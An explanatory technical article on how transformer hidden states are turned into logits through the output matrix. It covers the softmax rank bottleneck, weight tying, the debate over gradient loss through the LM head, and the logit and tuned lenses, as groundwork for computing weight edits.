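# How transformer hidden states map to output logits, and how that map is used to compute weight edits

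## How a hidden state becomes token probabilities

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies range from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to over 250,000 in BLOOM (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). Each position in the text has a vector of d numbers, called its hidden state. Near the end of the computation, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary.

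Because that multiplication is linear, we can also work backward from the scores we want, solving for the hidden state that would produce them or for a change to the model's weights that would produce that hidden state. This takes a little linear algebra, which comes after the forward calculation.

### The residual stream

The path of one prediction starts with a lookup. The embedding matrix E holds one vector of d numbers for each token, and the vector of the token at a given position is the first hidden state there, h_0. (Some models add a second vector that encodes the position.) A stack of L layers follows. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector of length d and adds it on:

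h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + v_ℓ

where a_ℓ is the output of the attention block in layer ℓ and v_ℓ the output of the feed-forward block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The hidden state at layer ℓ is the value of the sum at that point, and the last one, h_L, is h_0 plus everything that the L layers added. In small models d may be a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands.

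Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, a vector that layer 5 adds is still part of the sum at the last layer unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some neurons and attention heads do this. A change inside layer 5 can therefore affect the prediction both directly, through the vector the layer adds, and indirectly, by altering the input of every later layer.

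### Keys, values and neuron output vectors

Most of the weight edits in this literature change the feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input x, a normalised copy of the hidden state, by a first matrix W_in. It then applies a nonlinear function g to each entry of the result, and a second matrix W, the MLP output matrix, maps the outcome back to d numbers:

k = g(W_in x),  v = W k

The vector k has m entries, typically about four times d, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. If w_i stands for column i of W, the second equation is a weighted sum:

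v = k_1 w_1 + k_2 w_2 + … + k_m w_m

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expansion with row vectors. The column w_i is the output vector of neuron i. It stays the same for every input, and the activation k_i only sets how much of it goes into the residual stream. For example, if d = 2 and three neurons have output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) with activations 2, 0 and 1, the block adds 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, −1) = (3, −1).

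The letters k and v stand for "key" and "value", terms from a comparison with memory lookup that *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) developed for these blocks. The word "key" now has two meanings, which Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *KnowledgeDebugger*. Some papers treat each neuron as a memory cell whose key is its input weights and whose value is its output vector w_i, so a block holds exactly m pairs. Others treat the whole activation vector k as the key and W k as its value, which gives infinitely many pairs. Below, "key" always means the whole vector k that enters W, and "value" means the vector v = W k. This usage suits weight editing, where the goal is usually a new W that returns a different v for one particular k. It also applies however the block computes k, because it depends only on what enters W.

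### Final normalisation, logits and softmax

After the last layer the model rescales h_L. This final normalisation is usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm computes

h = γ ⊙ (h_L − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d entries of h_L, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. From here on, h without an index is the last hidden state after this step.

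The output matrix U has V rows, one per token, and d columns, so it has far more rows than columns. Its row for token t is the token output vector u_t. The model computes

z = U h, or for a single token, z_t = u_t · h

and z_t is the logit of token t. Papers also call U the unembedding matrix or the LM head, and those that write hidden states as rows, Ferrando and colleagues among them, print its transpose. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

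p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The step from h to z is linear, but the step from h_L to h is not. Multiplying h_L by ten leaves h unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero), so the length of the raw hidden state has no effect on the prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are the same operations for every input, and that only the division by σ varies. If σ is held constant, LayerNorm becomes a matrix multiplication plus a bias, which Ferrando and colleagues show can be merged into the matrix that follows. For the output layer, this means replacing U with U diag(γ), with the subtraction of the mean folded in too, and adding the fixed vector Uβ to the logits.

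Much of the work on logits and edits treats σ as fixed, explicitly or implicitly. This is reasonable for small changes to h_L. Adding a large vector usually raises σ, which shrinks the contribution of every other term in the sum and makes predictions based on a fixed σ inaccurate.

### A model with four tokens

A very small example, made up for the purpose, makes the formulas concrete. It has d = 2 and four tokens, with output vectors

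u_1 = (3, 1), u_2 = (3, −1), u_3 = (−3, 1), u_4 = (−3, −1)

The first coordinate of h separates tokens 1 and 2 from tokens 3 and 4 with a weight of 3, and the second separates tokens 1 and 3 from tokens 2 and 4 with a weight of 1. If the hidden state after final normalisation is h = (0.5, 1), the logit of token 1 is 3·0.5 + 1·1 = 2.5. The other logits are computed the same way.

| Token | u_t | Logit z_t | exp(z_t) | Probability p_t |
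| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.839 |
| 2 | (3, −1) | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.114 |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.042 |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.006 |

The exponentials add up to 14.520, and dividing each of them by that total gives the last column.

### What the probabilities depend on

Adding 2.5 to every logit in the table gives 5, 3, 2 and 0 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding any constant c to all logits multiplies the numerator and denominator of each probability by exp(c), so the factor cancels. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses the same fact in another form, with the log-probabilities equal to the logits minus one number that all tokens share. A single logit therefore carries no information by itself. Raising token 1's logit by 2 has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering every other token's logit by 2,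 but the resulting logit vectors differ, so a method that fits logits directly will treat the two changes differently.

Adding the same vector a to every row of U changes every logit by the same amount, a · h, so the probabilities do not change for any h. The model's behaviour therefore determines the token output vectors only up to a common shift.

Differences between logits survive any such shift. For two tokens a and b,

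z_a − z_b = (u_a − u_b) · h

and since the ratio p_a / p_b equals exp(z_a − z_b), this one dot product settles how much more likely a is than b. In the example u_1 − u_2 = (0, 2), so the difference is 2 and token 1 is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely as token 2. The first coordinate of h plays no part in that comparison. To make token 2 overtake token 1, one has to push the second coordinate below zero, and no change to the first coordinate will help.

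Training supplies the other formula that later calculations need. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_t for the correct token t, which written out in logits is

loss = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Its derivative with respect to a logit z_j is p_j, minus 1 if j is the correct token. As a vector this is p − e_t, where p holds the predicted probabilities and e_t is the one-hot vector of the correct token, with a 1 in place t and 0 elsewhere. Since z = U h, the chain rule multiplies by the transpose of U, and the gradient with respect to h is

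Uᵀ(p − e_t)

Godey and Artzi state this for many contexts at once, with the hidden states stacked as rows. For each context, the product expands to Σ_j p_j u_j − u_t, which is the average of the token output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the correct token's vector. A gradient descent step moves h towards u_t and away from that average. The gradient for the raw state h_L also includes the derivative of the final normalisation as a factor.

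If the correct token in the example is token 2, then p − e_2 is (0.839, −0.886, 0.042, 0.006), and multiplying by Uᵀ gives a gradient of about (−0.28, 1.76). A descent step of size 0.1 moves h from (0.5, 1) to about (0.53, 0.82) and raises the probability of token 2 from 0.114 to 0.155. The step mostly changes the second coordinate, because the first already contributes more to the logits of tokens 1 and 2 than to those of the others.

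### Least squares and the pseudoinverse

A gradient gives a direction for a small step. Reaching a particular result in a single step requires solving an equation A x = b, where A is a known matrix, b is the desired result and x is the unknown. If A = U and b is a list of desired logits, x is a hidden state. Weight edits lead to equations of the same kind, where the unknowns are the entries of the weight change.

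The rank of the matrix A is the number of its linearly independent columns, which equals the number of its linearly independent rows. It is also the dimension of the set of all vectors A x. The null space of A is the set of all x for which A x = 0. If A has n columns and rank r, its null space has dimension n − r.

When b lies outside the reachable set, no exact solution exists. A least-squares solution is an x that makes the error as small as possible, with the error measured as the length ‖A x − b‖. A tiny case has one unknown and two equations, x = 1 and x = 3. No number satisfies both, and least squares settles on x = 2. Setting the derivative of ‖A x − b‖² to zero gives the condition AᵀA x = Aᵀb, and if the columns of A are linearly independent, this has the single solution

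x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ b

The opposite trouble arises when the null space contains more than the zero vector, as it must whenever there are more unknowns than equations. Any null-space vector can then be added to a solution without changing A x, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the convention is to take the shortest. Ask, for instance, which hidden states of the four-token model give token 1 a logit of 5, with no demand on the other tokens. The condition is 3h_1 + h_2 = 5, where h_1 and h_2 are the two coordinates of h. The states (1, 2) and (2, −1) both satisfy it, and each has length 2.24. The shortest solution is (1.5, 0.5), with length 1.58. It is a multiple of u_1, and that is no accident, since any part of h at right angles to u_1 would add length and leave the logit alone. For a matrix A with linearly independent rows, the shortest exact solution is

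x = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ b

The pseudoinverse A⁺, or Moore-Penrose inverse, covers both situations and every mixture of them. For any A and b, x = A⁺b is a least-squares solution, and if there are several, it is the shortest. A⁺ equals the two formulas above where they apply, and the ordinary inverse where one exists. *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) lists the four conditions that Roger Penrose used to show that every A has exactly one pseudoinverse. For real matrices, the conditions are that AA⁺A = A, that A⁺AA⁺ = A⁺, and that AA⁺ and A⁺A are both symmetric. These conditions make AA⁺ an orthogonal projection, which sends a wanted result b to the nearest result that A can produce. For the equations x = 1 and x = 3, b is (1, 3) and AA⁺b is (2, 2).

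Software normally computes the pseudoinverse A⁺ from the singular value decomposition, which writes A as a rotation or reflection, a set of stretching factors (the singular values) and a second rotation or reflection. A⁺ reverses both rotations or reflections and replaces each nonzero singular value with its reciprocal, leaving zeros as zeros. A singular value close to zero, such as 0.001, becomes 1,000, so even a small component of b in that direction produces a huge x, whereas a value of exactly zero would contribute nothing. Numerical routines therefore treat singular values below some tolerance as zero. Another remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to AᵀA before inverting it, as in (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀb. This gives a shorter solution with a slightly worse fit, and it approaches A⁺b as λ goes to zero.

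## What the output matrix can and cannot express: weight tying and the rank limit, from 2016

The embedding matrix E and the output matrix U each contain one vector per token. Column t of E is the embedding of token t, so E has d rows and V columns, the same shape as Uᵀ. With d = 4,096 and V = 128,000, each matrix contains about 524 million numbers.

### Weight tying and the direct path

The two tables have the same size and describe the same tokens, so one table can serve as both. Setting U = Eᵀ, which is called weight tying, makes the output vector u_t identical to the embedding of token t. Ofir Press and Lior Wolf proposed it in 2016, as did Hakan Inan and colleagues, who arrived at it from a modified training loss that gives partial credit for words similar to the correct one. Both groups worked with recurrent networks, the usual language models of the time, and reported better predictions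 with fewer parameters.

The saving matters most in small models. Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026) trained several tied transformers as baselines for *MultiHashFormer*, a model that replaces the token tables with hash codes. Their smallest baseline has 25 million parameters in the shared table and 87 million in the layers, so a separate U would make it 22% larger. In their largest, with 2.8 billion parameters in the layers, a separate U would add about 2%. Open models partly fit this pattern. GPT-2 ties its matrices, and in the Qwen3 family of 2025, the dense models up to 4 billion parameters are tied and those from 8 billion upward are not. A later variant, Pseudo-Inverse Tying, links the tables through the pseudoinverse instead of the transpose. In a tied model, changing the row u_t also changes the input embedding of token t.

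Because the residual stream is a sum, the embedding of the current token is still one of its terms at the last layer. If the scale σ in the final normalisation is held fixed, this term adds separately to the logits, and the V-by-V matrix U E lists the amounts for all pairs of tokens. The entry in row a and column b is what the current token b adds to the logit of next token a, apart from anything the layers add. Elhage and colleagues called this the direct path. A model with no layers has only this path, so it can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token. They suggested that in larger models the direct path often represents pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

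Tying forces this path to be symmetric, because if U = Eᵀ, then U E = EᵀE. "Barack" must therefore add the same amount to the logit of "Obama" as "Obama" adds to the logit of "Barack". The diagonal entries are the squared lengths ‖u_t‖², which are positive, so each token also raises its own logit as the next token. The layers have to correct for both effects.

### The rank limit

U E has V² entries, but its rank is at most d, and the same limit applies to everything that passes through U. Take N different contexts and let the columns of a d-by-N matrix H be their last hidden states. The logits for all of them are

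Z = U H

Every column of Z is a weighted sum of the d columns of U, so Z has rank at most d. The log-probabilities for each context are its logits minus one shared number:

log p = z − (log Σ_j exp(z_j)) · 1

Here **1** stands for the vector of V ones. The subtraction adds only one new direction, the same for every context, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Sigsoftmax* and add that the limit is d if **1** is a weighted sum of the columns of U. Some models add a bias vector to the logits, which can raise the limit by one.

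*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) applies the rank limit to language. If the true log-probabilities of the next token, collected over many contexts, form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, then every model with hidden size d gives a wrong distribution for at least one of those contexts. Adding layers does not help, because it only changes H.

The four-token model from the first section shows what such a restriction looks like. Its output vectors are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so u_1 − u_2 and u_3 − u_4 are both (0, 2). It follows that z_1 − z_2 = z_3 − z_4 for every hidden state, and therefore

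p_1 / p_2 = p_3 / p_4

No context can make token 1 more likely than token 2 and also make token 3 less likely than token 4. Suppose the correct distribution in some context is (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). The hidden state with the lowest cross-entropy is then h = 0, which gives every token a probability of 0.25, as if the model had learned nothing about this context. This example has V − (d + 1) = 1 linear restriction on the log-probabilities. With V = 128,000 and d = 4,096, there are at least 123,903 independent restrictions of this kind.

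Despite the rank limit, we can choose any logits for up to d tokens if their output vectors are linearly independent and we don't constrain the other logits. We can use the shortest-solution formula from the first section to find a hidden state that produces them. Godey and Artzi prove a related result that needs only d = 2. If the V token output vectors lie at different points on a circle and h = α u_t, all tokens are equally likely at α = 0, and the probability of token t approaches 1 as α grows. So with a suitable U, the model can give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, to any accuracy, for any vocabulary size. They also cite a 2026 paper by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs that extends the result to the probabilities of several top tokens.

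A weight edit that specifies target values for a few logits therefore usually has an exact solution, while one that specifies all V usually has none. These results assume that h can be any vector. In practice, the final normalisation fixes the vector's length before γ and β are applied, so very large logits may be unreachable even when the linear equations have a solution.

### Tokens that can never rank first

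The rank limit also restricts how the logits can order the tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) show in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that with four tokens and d = 2, for example, at most 12 of the 24 possible orders can occur. The limit can even prevent a token from coming first for any hidden state, and they call such a token unargmaxable.

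A token cannot have a higher logit than every other token if its output vector u_t lies inside the convex hull of the other output vectors, meaning it is a weighted average of them. If u_t = Σ_i α_i u_i, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, then z_t = Σ_i α_i z_i, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. In the four-token model, a fifth token with output vector (1, 0) would have this problem. Sampling could still produce it, but greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, never would.

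David Demeter and colleagues found evidence of such tokens in small language models in 2020, using an approximate test. Grivas and colleagues wanted an exact answer for models in actual use. A token t can rank first if some h satisfies the V − 1 inequalities z_i < z_t. Linear programming can determine whether such an h exists, but it is slow, so they first ran a quick search. The search starts at h = u_t, and whenever some other token i ranks first, it reflects h across the plane on which tokens i and t have equal logits. Most tokens rank first within a few steps, and only the rest need the exact test.

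The models tested were 7 language models and 143 translation models, with hidden sizes from 256 to 1,024. Thirteen of the translation models had unargmaxable tokens, mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries, and none of the language models did. When d is in the hundreds, few token vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, so U will seldom prevent an edit from making a particular token the top prediction.

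### How much rank language needs

The bottleneck theorem matters in practice only if the true distribution has a high rank. Yang and colleagues believed that it does, though they could not prove it because nobody knows the true distribution. Their main argument was that predictions depend on context in too many subtle ways for a low rank to capture. For example, "Korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on US domestic history. If the rank were only a few hundred, a few hundred basic patterns would have to generate all such differences, and Yang and colleagues knew of no such set of patterns in linguistics.

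They also built a model without the limit, called a mixture of softmaxes. It computes several hidden states for the same context, turns each into a probability distribution with the same U, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not linear in the logits, so the rank argument no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, the change lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of a strong recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4, with 22 million parameters instead of 24 million. Kanai and colleagues removed the limit without extra parameters by multiplying each exponential in the softmax by a sigmoid, but plain softmax remained the usual choice.

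Izzo ran a more direct test in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (July 2026), counting which tokens follow a given string in the Pythia models' public training text. These counts give the distribution that would minimise the training loss if the model could represent any function. Izzo collected about 84,000 strings of different lengths and frequencies and fitted their distributions with two freely adjustable matrices, one in place of U and one in place of the hidden states. Their product had rank 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

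The fit came much closer to the counts than any fully trained Pythia model did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. Izzo concludes that the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues does not hold, at least for this sample. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns exact equality, because the fit is approximate. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions that a Pythia model makes in training, although the chosen strings occur about 254 billion times in total in the text. And with 2,560 free numbers per string, a close fit is easy to get wherever a string has only one or two observed continuations. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute most of these models' error to the rank limit, because their errors are far larger than the limit requires.

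Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) report a different kind of low rank in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Their matrix has one row for each opening text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit. They took the openings and continuations from separate documents, up to 10,000 of each, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

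The single-token limit only loosely constrains such a matrix. The columns for one fixed continuation have rank at most d, but a thousand continuations could bring the rank up to a thousand times d. In the open model OLMo-7b, approximations of rank 5 to 500 nevertheless worked well, and their error fell with rank along nearly the same power law when the matrix had 16 times fewer entries. The model learns this low-rank structure, which was absent at the start of training and appeared early on, whereas the rank limit of U is there from the start. Golowich and colleagues used the structure to write the logits for one prompt as a weighted sum of the logits for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, and then generated a coherent continuation using only the logits for those other prompts.

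### What the outputs reveal about U

Because of the rank limit, an observer can learn about the model's weights from its outputs. Anyone who collects complete logit vectors for more than d varied prompts can make them the columns of a matrix and compute its rank, which is normally the hidden size d. These columns span the same space as the columns of U. Any basis of this space equals U S for some invertible d-by-d matrix S, so the observer knows U up to a linear change of coordinates. With log-probabilities instead of logits, the calculation must account for the extra direction. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues and Matthew Finlayson and colleagues showed that this kind of recovery works on models behind commercial interfaces. Golowich and colleagues count it among the security consequences of the bottleneck.

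For any invertible matrix S, replacing U with U S and h with S⁻¹ h leaves the logits U h unchanged, so the same predictions are compatible with many different lengths and angles among the token output vectors. This matters for edits that choose the shortest hidden state among several solutions, since which one is shortest depends on the coordinates training happened to produce.

### Does the rank limit slow down training?

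A model that can represent a distribution may still have trouble learning it. Godey and Artzi argued in March 2026 that the bottleneck does more harm to learning than to what the model can represent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, p − e_t, has V entries, but the layers below receive only Uᵀ(p − e_t), which has d entries. This product removes any part of p − e_t that is orthogonal to the columns of U, so only the projection U U⁺(p − e_t) affects those layers.

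For a single context, the missing part of the gradient could not have improved h, because it describes logit changes that no change in h can produce. The argument concerns many contexts together. One gradient step changes the logit matrix by a matrix of rank at most about 2d, with d from the change in U and d from the change in the hidden states. The ideal change has a far higher rank. Suppose each context has a single observed next token, different for every context. Each context's gradient is then negative for its observed token and positive for all others. Godey and Artzi prove that a matrix of such gradients has a rank close to the number of distinct observed tokens, up to V − 1.

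They then measured how much of the logit gradient is lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, using 10,000 web documents. The lost part has 95 to 99% of the full gradient's length. It is perpendicular to the surviving part, so by Pythagoras the surviving part has between 14 and 31% of the length, which agrees with the cosine similarities of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 that they report. For comparison, projecting a vector onto a random d-dimensional subspace keeps about √(d/V) of its length, which is 18% for d = 4,096 and V = 128,000 (this calculation is not in their paper). U seems to preserve about as much of the gradient as a random subspace would. Better-chosen directions could preserve more, since fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the gradient in a Pythia model.

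Two experiments were meant to show that the loss does harm. The first compared eight models with about 2 billion parameters, trained on 11 billion tokens. All had the same layers and a hidden size of 4,096, but U was the product of two smaller matrices, which limited its rank to a value between 32 and 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss 16 times sooner. The average benchmark score rose from 41.4 at rank 32 to 48.9 at rank 2,048 and 49.4 at rank 4,096. The second experiment used an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats one symbol. A transformer with d = 576 learned it easily with 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate tested, whether or not E and U were tied.

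Murugan (2026) disputed the interpretation in August, in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, a study developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Lowering the rank of U also restricts which distributions the model can represent, so the first experiment could not separate that effect from the effect of a lower-rank gradient. Murugan kept the ordinary logits and the ordinary update of U, and lowered only the rank of the gradient that goes back into the layers. The table compares this with lowering the rank of U itself.

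| Model | Rank kept | Added loss, gradient only | Added loss, low-rank U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 8,192 tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

The low-rank U always did more damage, so the comparison by Godey and Artzi probably overstates the effect of the gradient. But the gradient alone still accounts for a third of the damage in the last row and more than two thirds at rank 4. Murugan also points out that the harm from removing directions the layers already receive does not show that the layers would benefit from the missing ones. The missing directions are still used to train U, because its own gradient, (p − e_t)hᵀ, contains all of them. Removing them from the update of U raised the loss by 0.63.

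Murugan's objection to SpamLang is that too little data could explain the failure. Each sequence repeats one symbol 64 times, so the 300 or so occurrences per symbol in the largest setting come from only about five separate sequences. When a small model had to learn a shuffled mapping between symbols, it reached 100% accuracy with 128 sequences of length 1 per symbol but 27% with two sequences of length 64, although the number of training positions was the same. This makes the explanation plausible, but Murugan did not repeat the original experiment, and the largest model in the reply has 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the models it criticises.

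In October 2026, Godey and Artzi presented a partial remedy in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They add a second output component that points to an earlier position in the text and predicts the token found there. The model mixes this prediction with the usual one, which gives the gradient a route to the layers that bypasses U. With 1.7 billion parameters, such models reached the final loss of ordinary ones 1.25 times faster with full attention, and twice as fast with attention limited to the most recent 256 tokens. Predictions improved even for tokens that the models did not copy. Based on targeted interventions, Godey and Artzi attribute most of the gain to the new gradient route. The speed-up alone would not show this, because the mixture also frees the predictions from the rank limit and makes copying easier to learn.

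## Reading earlier layers through the output matrix, from 2020

A model applies U only to the last hidden state. But the hidden states at all layers have d entries, so we can multiply any of them by U and see which tokens get the highest scores. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger, tried this on GPT-2 in the post *interpreting GPT* and named the method the logit lens.

### The logit lens in GPT-2

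The logit lens takes the hidden state at layer ℓ and applies the model's own last steps to it:

q_ℓ = softmax(U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the final normalisation, and q_ℓ is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues point out that the lens in effect sets the additions of all later layers to zero. It gives a sensible answer only if h_ℓ already stores its information along the directions that U uses to compute logits.

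This was often the case in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and d = 1,600. The test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then improved, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. For example, the top guess after "GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor" in some layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones.

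nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input. Because GPT-2 ties its matrices, the lens does show the current token before the first layer. After a single layer, however, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Readers objected that KL divergence is not a true distance, and a second measurement, taken from the input instead of the output, showed a much smaller jump. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257.

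The lens can miss information that earlier layers carry. In a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word ranks first only in the very last layers. The model must have carried some representation of it through the earlier layers in a form that U does not decode.

The lens is not certain to work. A model could make exactly the same predictions with every layer first rotating the hidden state, and the lens would then give meaningless results. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training tends to avoid such rotations, though neither rules them out. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

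### Neurons, matrices and gradients as token lists

The vector that we multiply by U doesn't have to be a hidden state. It can be anything that the model adds to one, including a fixed column of a weight matrix. For a feed-forward block with neuron output vectors w_i, multiplying the output v by U gives

U v = k_1 U w_1 + … + k_m U w_m

Each entry of the vector U w_i is the amount that neuron i adds directly to one token's logit per unit of activation, with the scale σ in the final normalisation held fixed. In the four-token model from the first section, a neuron with output vector (1, −1) has U w_i = (2, 4, −4, −2), so it mainly promotes token 2 and suppresses token 3. A negative activation reverses these effects. In 2021 and 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues took the tokens with the highest entries in U w_i as the ones a neuron promotes. This method needs no input text because w_i is part of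 the weights.

Guy Dar and colleagues extended this method to whole weight matrices in 2022. For the MLP output matrix W, the columns of U W are the lists for all m neurons. Comparing a neuron's input weights with the token embeddings in E shows which tokens would activate it most. An attention head moves information from one position to another through a d-by-d matrix M, and the entry of U M E in row a and column b is what attending to token b adds to the logit of token a. These tables are large. With V = 128,000 and m = 16,384, U W has about 2.1 billion entries for one layer. Their rows refer to tokens rather than to the coordinates of a model's hidden state, so two models with the same vocabulary can be compared even if their hidden sizes differ.

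*Backward Lens* (2024), by Shahar Katz and colleagues, applies the projection to training gradients. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the value v at one position. The gradient with respect to W is the outer product δ kᵀ, so a gradient descent step of size η changes W by −η δ kᵀ. For the same key k, this step changes the block's output by −η‖k‖² δ. The tokens with the highest entries in −U δ are therefore the ones that the step directly promotes for this key.

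In the first section's example, token 2 was the correct token and the gradient with respect to h was about (−0.28, 1.76). Multiplying the negative of this gradient by U gives about 2.6 for token 2, 0.9 for token 4, −0.9 for token 1 and −2.6 for token 3. The step also promotes token 4, which isn't part of the training example, because tokens 2 and 4 have the same second coordinate.

All of these readings cover only the direct path from a vector to the logits and leave out its effects through later layers.

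### Why the plain reading fails

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family, and tried to fix this by running the last layer on h_ℓ before applying U. Even with this change, GPT-Neo-2.7B gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, according to Belrose and colleagues. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token is often just the input token.

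The lens can also be biased, giving some tokens too much probability on average over a large amount of text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the KL divergence between the average final distribution and the average lens distribution. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. A change in the reading from one layer to the next may therefore come from the lens rather than from new evidence the model has processed.

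Part of the problem is that the later layers' additions need not average to zero. If they always include some constant vector, the model can rely on it, but the lens leaves it out. Another part is that a few coordinates of the hidden state can have far larger variance than the rest, and these coordinates differ between layers. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance of the hidden states. After removing them, Belrose and colleagues found that the layers' covariance matrices gradually become less similar as the layers get further apart, which they call representational drift.

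A made-up example shows how drift can change a logit lens reading. Suppose the four-token model has the hidden state (1, −0.5) at some middle layer, and the remaining layers together rotate it by 90 degrees, giving (0.5, 1). We leave out normalisation. The final logits are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, as in the first section, so the model predicts token 1. The logit lens at the middle layer gives 2.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −2.5, which ranks token 2 first. The middle state contains all the information needed to predict token 1, but in different coordinates from the final state.

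### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns the change of coordinates. For each layer it has a d-by-d matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, and it computes

q_ℓ = softmax(U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, and A_ℓ corrects for drift. U and the rest of the model stay fixed. Training starts from the identity matrix and minimises

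E[KL(p ‖ q_ℓ)]

where p is the model's final distribution for the same position. The target is what the model predicts, not the token that actually comes next in the text. Otherwise the lens could learn to predict the next token from information that the model itself doesn't use. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. Learning a separate output matrix for each layer would require V × d numbers instead of about d², and in their tests it trained more slowly and often ended with worse predictions.

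The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its bias was much smaller. It also made the earlier layers of BLOOM and GPT-Neo readable. Lenses trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, and the loss was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). That supports drift as an explanation for the failures of the logit lens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so fine-tuning seems to leave the coordinates mostly unchanged.

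The lens could predict well by using features that merely correlate with the answer, rather than the features the model uses. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in h_ℓ that most influence the lens's output. They erased a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value, and measured its influence as the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after. The search finds the most influential direction first, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions in the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output.

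At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens output and their influence on the model output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction with a large influence on the lens output was unimportant to the model output. A second test, on Pythia 160M, compared how the two outputs changed when the part of a hidden state in the ten most influential directions was replaced with the corresponding part from another text. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

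These tests cover whole directions and the whole output distribution, so they don't show whether a particular token near the top of a reading corresponds to something the model uses in its computation at that layer. It may not, because the training loss rewards the lens for predicting the final answer as early as possible from any clues in h_ℓ.

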